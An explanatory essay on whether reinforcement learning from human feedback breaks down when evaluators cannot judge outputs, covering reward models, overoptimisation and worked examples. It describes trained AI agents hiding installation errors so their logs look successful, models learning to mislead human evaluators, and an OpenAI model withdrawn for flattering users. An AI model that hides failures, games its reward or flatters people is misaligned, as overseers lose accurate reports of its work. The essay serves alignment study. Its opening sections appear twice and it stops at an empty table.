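# Does human-feedback alignment break down once AI outputs exceed what evaluators can judge?

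## How does training on human feedback work, and what does it assume about the judges?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer. The first stage of training a language model teaches it to predict the next word of text from the internet. The resulting model can continue text plausibly but has no particular tendency to answer questions, follow instructions or stick to the truth. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually pick the better of two answers, and RLHF turns many such choices into a score that a training algorithm can raise.

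RLHF therefore depends heavily on its evaluators, the people who judge outputs during training or testing. Some AI safety researchers have long argued that RLHF works only while evaluators can tell good work from bad, and that beyond that point it rewards convincing answers over correct ones. Assessing this argument requires knowing where human judgement enters training and what it means for an output to be beyond someone's ability to judge.

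Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) established the method for modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and game-playing agents from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach one simulated robot to do backflips. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Current training also uses AI graders, which are models that score other models' outputs, and verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as unit tests or proof checkers. Both change the source of the score,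 but the algorithm still trains the model to increase it.

### From a choice between two programs to a trained model

Suppose a user asks for a program that takes a list of numbers and returns the largest sum of one or more consecutive numbers in the list. The developers want the model to get better at requests like this, so they need feedback on whether the program is correct.

Developers begin with a model that already produces passable answers. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Developers then give the model the same programming request several times. It picks each word partly at random, so it produces a different program each time. Program A might be terse and correct, while program B has clear variable names and helpful comments but wrongly returns zero whenever every number in the list is negative.

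An evaluator now compares the two programs by trying both on a couple of short lists of positive numbers. The evaluator sees the right answer each time and chooses B because it is easier to read. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than they gave absolute scores. Ouyang and colleagues had their evaluators rank four to nine outputs at once, which collects data efficiently because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

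The next step is to fit a reward model, a second neural network that reads a request $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The link between these numbers and the evaluators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise preferences into scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B. The formula makes this depend only on the gap between the two scores. Evaluators choose the higher-scoring output about 73% of the time when the gap is one and about 95% of the time when it is three. When the gap is zero, they choose each output 50% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting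 it to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$.

Each entry in this data contains a request, two programs and a choice between them, but no record of whether either program works.

Finally the developers train the language model itself, which at this stage they call the policy and write as $\pi$. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. No human looks at these outputs as they go by. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 requests for this step without a single human label on them. What the algorithm maximises, on average over requests and outputs, is

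$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the predicted approval. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a given program, the logarithm is about 3, and the program loses $3\beta$ from its score. The developers choose $\beta$: a large value keeps the policy close to where it began, and a small one lets it chase the score. (The full InstructGPT objective has a third term, which mixes in some ordinary next-word prediction so that the model doesn't lose older skills.)

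The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for outputs like those it learned from. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tested this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) by training several policies, with penalties of different strengths, to summarise Reddit posts. Evaluators liked the summaries more after mild optimisation. With stronger optimisation, their approval fell behind what the reward model predicted and then dropped, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Pushing a measured reward so far that the quality it stood for declines is called overoptimisation.

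If enough comparisons resemble the one between the two programs above, the reward model will score readable, well-commented code highly, and the policy will learn to write it. That is an improvement, but the comparisons give no information about how code handles lists of negative numbers, so training doesn't push the policy to handle them.

### Three quantities and the assumption that joins them

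The example contains three different things that are easy to run together. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, give each its own symbol, and their programming task makes the differences concrete:

- Whether the output is right ($R^*$). A program counts as right if it passes every test that people wrote for the problem without a time limit, 34 tests on average.
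- Whether a human says that it is right ($R^{\text{human}}$). A student has ten minutes with the program and may run it and write tests of their own.
- What the training signal predicts that the human would say ($R^{\text{train}}$). Normally this is the reward model's score. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they used a cheap imitation of their evaluators' habits: a program scores 1 if it passes the two simplest tests.

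Training raises the predicted approval of a model's outputs, but developers want the outputs to be right. Training therefore relies on the assumption that, among the outputs the policy actually produces, higher predicted approval goes with higher real approval, and higher real approval goes with being right.

Developers can repair one half of that assumption more easily than the other. If the reward model mispredicts what evaluators would say, developers can show evaluators the policy's latest outputs and refit the model. Christiano and colleagues found this necessary. When they collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. Fresh comparisons don't help when the evaluators' own judgment is wrong, because evaluators who approve of wrong outputs will approve of them again.

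In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used 60,000 comparisons to train models to summarise. The models became what they called "smart copiers", mostly lifting whole sentences from the source. Evaluators preferred the results even to summaries written by people, possibly because some evaluators used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The researchers warned, rightly I think, that success with the same pool of evaluators shows only that the model has fitted the ratings, not whether the ratings capture what anyone cares about.

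## How does training on human feedback work, and what does it assume about the judges?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer. A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. This teaches it to continue text plausibly but gives it no particular tendency to answer questions, follow instructions or stick to the truth. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually pick the better of two, and RLHF turns many such choices into a score that a training algorithm can raise.

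RLHF therefore depends heavily on its evaluators, the people who judge outputs during training or testing. Some AI safety researchers have long argued that it works only while evaluators can tell good work from bad, and that beyond that point it rewards convincing answers over correct ones. Assessing that argument requires knowing where human judgement enters training and what it means for an output to be beyond someone's ability to judge.

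Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) established the method for modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach one simulated robot to do backflips. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and called the result InstructGPT. Evaluators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Current training also uses AI graders, which are models that score other models' outputs, and verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a unit test or a proof checker. Both change the source of the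 score, but the training algorithm still adjusts the model to increase it.

### From a choice between two programs to a trained model

Suppose a user asks for a program that takes a list of numbers and returns the largest total you can get by adding up one or more consecutive numbers in the list. The developers want the model to get better at requests like this, so they need feedback on whether the program is correct.

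Developers begin with a model that already produces passable answers. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The developers then give this starting model the same programming request several times. The model picks each word partly at random, so it produces a different program each time. Suppose program A is terse and correct, while program B has clear variable names and helpful comments but wrongly returns zero whenever every number in the list is negative.

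An evaluator now compares the two programs by trying both on a couple of short lists of positive numbers. Both give the right answer each time, and the evaluator chooses B because it is easier to read. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than they gave absolute scores. Ouyang and colleagues had their evaluators rank between four and nine outputs at once, which collects data efficiently because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

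The next step is to fit a reward model, a second neural network that reads a request $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The link between these numbers and the evaluators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise preferences into scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B. In the formula, this depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of zero, evaluators are equally likely to choose either output. With a gap of one, they choose the higher-scoring output about 73% of the time, and with a gap of three, about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to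 make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$.

Each entry in this data holds a request, two programs and a choice. No field records whether either program works.

Finally the developers train the language model itself, which at this stage they call the policy and write as $\pi$. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. No human rates these outputs one by one: Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 requests for this step without any human labels. What the algorithm maximises, on average over requests and outputs, is

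$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the predicted approval. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a given program, the logarithm is about 3, and the program loses $3\beta$ from its score. The developers choose $\beta$: a large value keeps the policy close to where it began, and a small one lets it chase the score. (The full InstructGPT objective has a third term, which mixes in some ordinary next-word prediction so that the model doesn't lose older skills.)

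The penalty is there partly because the reward model is reliable only for outputs like those it learned from. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested this by training several policies to summarise Reddit posts with penalties of different strengths. With mild optimisation, evaluators liked the summaries more. With stronger optimisation, they liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. This is overoptimisation, which means optimising a measured reward so much that the quality it was meant to represent declines.

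If enough comparisons resemble the one between the two programs above, the reward model will score readable, well-commented code highly, and the policy will learn to write it. This is an improvement, but those comparisons contain no information about whether the code handles lists of negative numbers, so training doesn't push the policy to handle them.

### Three quantities and the assumption that joins them

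The example contains three different things that are easy to run together. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, give each its own symbol, and their programming task makes the differences concrete:

- Whether the output is right ($R^*$). A program counts as right if it passes every test that people wrote for the problem without a time limit, 34 tests on average.
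- Whether a human says that it is right ($R^{\text{human}}$). A student has ten minutes with the program and may run it and write tests of their own.
- What the training signal predicts that the human would say ($R^{\text{train}}$). Normally this is the reward model's score. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they used a cheap imitation of their evaluators' habits: a program scores 1 if it passes the two simplest tests.

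Developers want outputs that are right, but training raises predicted approval. This approach assumes that, among the outputs the policy actually produces, higher predicted approval goes with higher real approval, and higher real approval goes with being right.

One half of that assumption is easier to repair than the other. If the reward model mispredicts evaluators' judgments, developers can show evaluators the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model on their responses. Christiano and colleagues found that they needed to do this. When they collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. New comparisons don't help with the other half, because evaluators who approve of wrong outputs will approve of more of them when asked again.

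In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used 60,000 comparisons to train models to summarise. The results were what they called "smart copiers", models that mostly lifted whole sentences from the source. Evaluators preferred these summaries to ones people had written, though not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences, possibly because some evaluators used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues warned that a good result with the same evaluators who trained the model shows only that the model has fitted their ratings, not whether the ratings capture what anyone cares about.

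In the follow-up, Stiennon and colleagues gave their evaluators detailed instructions, a shared chat room for questions and regular feedback. The evaluators then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). But this fix depended on the researchers being able to recognise a good summary themselves.

The assumption can hold even if evaluators make mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model allows for some inconsistency, and Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random. Random mistakes average out over many comparisons, so long as the better output wins more often than not, but shared mistakes don't. If 70% of evaluators choose program B for its comments, the best-fitting reward model scores B about 0.85 higher than A, and adding more evaluators of the same kind only makes that estimate more precise.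 *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, similarly warns that an unknown systematic bias in the teacher can lead to poor inferences about preferences. Agreement among evaluators doesn't protect against shared mistakes, since two people who both forget about negative numbers will still agree with each other. The InstructGPT evaluators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but that figure measures only their consistency.

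The researchers acknowledged this dependence from the start. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a 2017 post about the original work, describes the algorithm's performance as "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about what looks correct. Its example is a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The developers addressed this by adding visual cues to the scene. Stiennon and colleagues likewise offer their method for tasks where people can feasibly evaluate the outputs, and leave other tasks to future work.

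### When an output exceeds its evaluator

RLHF requires evaluators only to judge outputs, which can be easy even when an output is better than anything they could produce. Few of us could work out the joint movements for a robot's backflip, but we can see whether the robot lands one.

A model's outputs exceed an evaluator's competence, on a given task and within a given time limit, when the evaluator's verdicts no longer reliably separate right outputs from wrong ones. Reliability is a matter of degree, and a useful measure of it is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts as right. Someone who accepts wrong programs as often as right ones gives no information about correctness, and someone who accepts wrong programs more often than right ones gives a misleading signal. The definition includes the evaluator and the time limit because changing either can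 change the verdict. A student who misses the negative-number bug in ten minutes might find it in an afternoon, and a specialist who knows this kind of bug might find it in one minute.

The most obvious cause is that evaluators lack the necessary knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues generally told evaluators to skip items that needed expertise they didn't have, though some evaluators used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. Skipping items avoids bad labels, but the reward model then has to extrapolate in the fields where expertise matters.

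Other evaluators have the knowledge but too little time to use it. In the 2017 experiments, contractors typically spent three to five seconds on each pair of clips, and each clip lasted a second or two. On the game Qbert, an agent that learned from the contractors' choices never got past the first level. An agent that learned from a simulated judge with access to the true score eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate. They had only one run with real people, so the result is suggestive at best, but it is what one would expect if human judgment limited the agent.

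Volume is a separate problem, since a person may be able to check any one of ten thousand programs but not all of them. RLHF was partly meant to address this. People judged less than 1% of an agent's behaviour, and the reward model extrapolated to the rest. That helps less when a decision depends on the whole body of work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect AI agents to produce so much research that reviewers will feel pressure to hurry and will miss more errors.

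They also describe a harder case, in which the evaluator lacks the concepts needed to judge the output. An AI system could support a conclusion with unfamiliar ideas, or with rules of thumb drawn from more data than any person could read. More time may not help, and there may be no better expert to hire. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, since the second group lumps together many different kinds. One commenter expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks.

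A system can therefore exceed its evaluators' ability to judge on one task but not on another, so there is no single point at which AI outputs in general pass beyond human judgement. The same model might write a cover letter that anyone can assess, a Finnish translation that an evaluator who reads no Finnish can't assess, and a program that a specialist could check in an hour.

Bowkis and colleagues, borrowing terms from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria of success and an answer that experts reliably agree on. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, needs judgement, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge, and crisp ones hard. Whether a photograph shows a bus is a fuzzy question that nearly everyone gets right, while whether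 a program is correct is a crisp one that an evaluator with ten minutes can get wrong. But somebody can later run all 34 tests on the program and find out how often the evaluators erred. There is no such answer key for a fuzzy task that people judge badly, such as deciding whether a pile of related experiments shows that an AI system is safe, so the false positive rate can't be measured directly.

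## Why would it fail once the judges cannot tell right from wrong?

The argument that RLHF fails beyond its evaluators' competence has five premises:

1. Training makes an output more likely when the training signal scores it higher.
2. The training signal reproduces the evaluators' consistent mistakes as well as their good judgements.
3. On tasks beyond the evaluators' competence, some wrong outputs win more approval than the right ones.
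4. The model can produce those wrong outputs, and training finds them.
5. Nothing else in training favours right outputs strongly enough to cancel the evaluators' mistake.

When all five premises hold for a task, enough training makes the model's outputs more convincing and less correct. If wrong outputs get only as much approval as right ones, training stops improving correctness but doesn't reduce it. Premise 1 just describes what a working reinforcement learning algorithm does. The other four are empirical, and each could be true of one model and task but false of another.

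Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives the usual reason to expect evaluators to fall behind on more and more tasks. He sketches a graph with one line for the difficulty of tasks that models can do, which rises steadily with AI progress, and another for the difficulty of tasks that people can reliably evaluate, which stays flat. He expects RLHF to start failing around the point where the lines cross. His example is a model that writes an entire code base, since programmers already miss many of the bugs in each other's code. The sketch contains no data and puts all tasks on a single scale of difficulty. It makes more sense to imagine a separate graph for each kind of task, with the lines crossing at different times.

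### Which mistakes does training learn?

Random mistakes in the training signal make it less efficient but don't reverse it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through a simple case in which the score $\hat{X}$ is an output's true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both follow a normal distribution, then each extra point of score brings, on average,

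$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

extra points of quality. If quality and noise vary equally, half of any gain in the score is real. The gain is smaller than the score suggests, but selecting for a higher score never lowers expected quality.

Experiments with noisy labels are consistent with this. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model as a simulated evaluator and sampled its choices at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities. Of its 300,000 choices, 33.6% went against its own scores. Reward models trained on these choices still improved with more data, in roughly the same pattern as with noiseless choices, though the fit was a little looser.

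If the mistakes are consistent, however, a reward model can learn them. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best prediction of their ratings includes the errors. If evaluators reliably reward helpful comments and overlook negative numbers, a larger reward model will reproduce that mistake more faithfully.

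This requires the mistakes to be regular enough to learn and common enough to appear in the data. An evaluator's one-off confusion about an obscure theorem probably won't affect what the system learns. Yudkowsky also claims that an AI system which perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them. That claim needs a further argument, because some predictable errors, such as a preference for well-commented code, are not lethal. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a forum post about this passage, also says that its writer doesn't understand the claim and asks what is missing.

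### A worked example

Suppose a model gives the following mix of answers to a certain kind of hard question, and evaluators approve of each type at the rate shown.

| Type of answer | Share before training | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 90% |
| Wrong but convincing | 10% | 95% |
| Visibly wrong | 60% | 5% |

The evaluators approve of 39.5% of the model's answers. They look fairly competent, since they misjudge only 15.5% of the answers.

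The RLHF objective has an exact solution. The ideal trained policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\text{approval}(y)/b}$$

Here $b$ is the strength of the drift penalty, so a smaller $b$ means stronger training. Aouad and colleagues use the same formula to represent an idealised version of RLHF, which real training algorithms only approximate. The example uses the approval rate itself as the reward.

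With $b = 0.1$, correct answers get a weight of $0.3 \times e^{9}$, or about 2,431. Convincing wrong answers get $0.1 \times e^{9.5}$, about 1,336, and visibly wrong ones get $0.6 \times e^{0.5}$, about 1. Dividing by the total makes 65% of the trained model's answers correct. Other values of $b$ give these results:

| Strength of training | Correct | Wrong but convincing | Visibly wrong | Overall approval |
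|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 60% | 39.5% |
| $b = 0.2$ | 69% | 29% | 2% | 90% |
| $b = 0.1$ | 65% | 35% | under 0.1% | 92% |
| $b = 0.05$ | 52% | 48% | 0% | 92% |
| $b = 0.02$ | 20% | 80% | 0% | 94% |
| $b = 0.01$ | 2% | 98% | 0% | 95% |

Mild training helps a lot because it mostly removes the visibly wrong answers. Once those are gone, further training mainly favors convincing wrong answers over correct ones, because the wrong ones score five points higher.

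If the top two approval rates were swapped, so that evaluators approved 95% of correct answers and 90% of convincing wrong ones, over 99% of the model's answers would be correct after strong training ($b = 0.01$). Yet the evaluators' error rate on the original answers would fall only from 15.5% to 13.5%. If they instead kept the original approval rates for correct and convincing wrong answers but learned to reject every visibly wrong one, their error rate would fall further, to 12.5%, but still only 2% of the model's answers would be correct after the same training.

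The outcome of strong training therefore depends on how the most convincing wrong answers rank against the right ones, rather than on how often evaluators err on average. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar condition for AI monitors, whose guarantees hold despite a checker's errors only if those errors don't reverse the ranking of the monitor's verdicts.

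Training also raises the evaluators' false positive rate, even though the evaluators stay the same. Before training, most of the model's wrong answers are easy to spot, so evaluators accept only 18% of the wrong answers. After training with $b = 0.1$, nearly all of the remaining wrong answers are convincing, and evaluators accept 95% of the wrong answers. Testing evaluators on an untrained model's mistakes can therefore make them look far more reliable than they will be on the trained model's.

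### How quality rises and then falls

The example leaves out the reward model, which makes its own mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that strong optimisation made summaries worse, but measuring the effect in detail takes more human labels than most researchers can afford.

Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the humans with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT work. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and used the gold model to check whether the language model's answers had really improved.

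They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far the policy had moved, they took the average of the logarithm that appears in the drift penalty (the KL divergence) and called its square root $d$. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, closely followed these curves:

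$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between methods and can vary with the reward model. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the drift penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly that improvement wears off.

Both curves rise and then fall. Best-of-$n$ sampling reaches its best quality at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the answers are no better than the starting model's. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

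Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better answers. A language model five times larger gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as the smaller model's. The penalty for drifting from that starting point didn't improve quality at any given distance and worked much like stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

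The simple independent noise described above can't explain the decline, because it only shrinks gains. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the reward model's failures on outputs unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might score length highly, and the policy might then write answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

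In these experiments the gold model is right by definition. The curves therefore measure the gap between a reward model and its evaluator, which developers can narrow by collecting new comparisons. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a reinforcement learning run into $k$ rounds, with fresh labels for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. They say the main limitation of their set-up is that it leaves out the gap between what evaluators choose and what people actually want. Optimizing for evaluators' approval could plausibly make quality rise and then fall in a similar way, since approval is also an imperfect stand-in for correctness, but the experiments don't show how soon quality would start to fall.

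In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fit these methods when GPT-4 judged quality. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

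Aouad and colleagues added the number of comparisons to the picture. They found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly with

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the drift that developers allow. This grows very slowly with data: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The simulated evaluator was again right by definition, so even with perfect judges, developers need far more data to make much stronger optimisation worthwhile.

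### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators can also prefer a worse output because they don't see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. Its evaluator sees limited evidence, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and gives feedback based on how good they expect the result to be.

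In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Installing both is worth 11 points, installing only the driver is worth 1, and installing the driver but failing to install CUDA is worth −4. The agent can also turn off error messages for the CUDA installation. If that installation then fails, the log looks exactly as if the agent had stopped after the driver. Hiding a failure carries an additional penalty, whose size they don't specify. Suppose the penalty is 5 points, so a hidden failure is worth −9, and CUDA installs successfully half the time.

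Now suppose that an evaluator who sees the short log thinks there is a 20% chance that it hides a failure. To this evaluator the log is worth $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-9) = -1$, which is better than a visible failure at −4. Averaging over successes and failures gives:

| What the agent does | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
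| Installs CUDA and hides any errors | 1 | 5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −1 |

Training on this evaluator's feedback teaches the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the evaluator rates the agent higher, and overestimates it more, than if it had followed the truly best policy. This can happen without any plan to deceive, as long as the evaluator too readily assumes that silence means success. With these numbers, an evaluator who put the chance of a hidden failure above 50% would teach the agent to show its errors.

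But too much suspicion from the evaluator causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 20% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver. An evaluator who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 60% values the short log at −5. Attempting the installation in plain view is worth −1 on average, both in truth and to the evaluator. Since −1 is higher than −5, training teaches the agent to attempt it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the agent does worse in order to stop the evaluator from underestimating it. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole supervision meeting proving how much work they did last week and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

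They prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these two faults, if what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, without any randomness, and the policies that look best are different from those that are best. The proof uses the fact that how good a policy looks equals how good it is, plus the evaluator's average overestimate, minus their average underestimate. So if a policy looks better than the best one but is worse, the evaluator must, on average, overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

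That step doesn't depend on why the evaluator's estimate is wrong, so it should also apply to someone who sees the whole log but can't understand it. *RLHS* (2025) similarly argues that RLHF goes wrong wherever evaluators are significantly uncertain, including about the future. It proposes that evaluators rate outcomes they have already experienced.

Lang and colleagues confirmed their calculations with simulated evaluators in these toy settings, but this doesn't show how often the faults occur in practice. They also tried telling the training algorithm exactly what the evaluator believes on seeing each log. The agent then learned the best policy in three of four test cases, whereas ordinary RLHF had failed in all four. They attributed one of the three successes to luck. This remedy can fail because different sets of values can lead to identical feedback, even with unlimited comparisons.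 It also requires knowledge of people's beliefs that developers don't have. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests, for some cases, training the reward model only on what the evaluator saw, in the hope that it will then generalise to complete records.

### Would the failure be sudden or gradual?

Failure on a single kind of task could be quite sudden. In the worked example with $b = 0.01$, if approval of correct answers falls from two points above that of convincing wrong answers to two points below, the share of correct answers drops from 96% to 29%. With $b = 0.1$, the same change only lowers it from 79% to 71%. The harder developers train, the more a small decline in the evaluators' judgement matters. The agent installing CUDA also switches abruptly from showing errors to hiding them when the evaluator's suspicion falls below the threshold.

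A general-purpose model does many kinds of task, and evaluators will lose the ability to judge them at different times. Its overall quality would then decline gradually even if it failed abruptly on each task. Gao and colleagues found smooth curves, which also suggest gradual change. However, they caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and that the trends might not hold for models that can.

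Yudkowsky expects a sharp gain in capabilities to break many of alignment's preconditions at about the same time. His evidence is human evolution. Contraception and much other technology arrived very quickly compared with natural selection, and they separated people's behaviour from reproductive success. This seems like weak evidence about how fast alignment would fail, because it is a single case and natural selection differs from RLHF in many ways.

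A gradual failure might give developers little warning. In the worked example, approval rises from 90% to 95% while the share of correct answers falls from 69% to 2%. Stopping at $b = 0.2$ would avoid most of the damage, but developers couldn't identify that point from the approval figures. They would need an independent measure of correctness, at least for a sample of answers.

### What could stop it?

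Convincing wrong answers might be rare. If they made up one in a thousand of the model's original answers instead of one in ten, with visibly wrong answers making up the difference, training with $b = 0.01$ would leave about 67% of answers correct. In the idealised formula, their rarity only delays the problem, and lowering $b$ to 0.005 would leave about 1% correct. But real training can reinforce only the answers that the model produces, so a sufficiently rare mistake might never come up. How often a model makes convincing mistakes, and whether more capable models make them more often, are empirical questions.

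Another source of feedback could also reverse the ranking. Suppose developers catch a random 10% of the convincing wrong answers and give them a score of zero. The average score for convincing wrong answers falls from 95% to 85.5%, below the 90% for correct answers, and strong training now leads to over 99% correct answers. Catching just over 5% would be enough here to put correct answers ahead. So the argument doesn't imply that developers must be able to check everything. But the 10% has to be a random sample of the mistakes. If the checks always miss a certain kind of wrong answer, that kind keeps its 95% approval, and strong training shifts the model towards it.

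## Has training on approval made models more convincing without making them more correct?

The most direct evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who compared people's verdicts on model outputs with the correct answers, before and after training. After training, people approved of the outputs more often, although the outputs were hardly any more correct. Other researchers later found faults in the training code that probably inflated this result. The evidence is stronger for a related case, training on ratings from a product's users, where OpenAI released and then withdrew a model that flattered people.

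### An experiment with real evaluators

Wen and colleagues used the programming task described earlier and QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words and fragments of words). For each QuALITY question, they kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and argue for its choice.

The models were Llama-2-7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs. Each has about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate good answers, then applied reinforcement learning in three separate runs. Two of the runs trained the question-answering model. One used a task-specific reward model, fitted to people's verdicts on arguments for answers to questions like these. The other used a general reward model, fitted to choices from Chatbot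 Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies to their own prompts. The third run rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests.

Human evaluators then judged each model's outputs on 250 questions per dataset, without knowing whether an output came from before or after the reinforcement learning. For the reading questions, 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to read the argument, consult the passage and decide which answer was right. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

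| Training run | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
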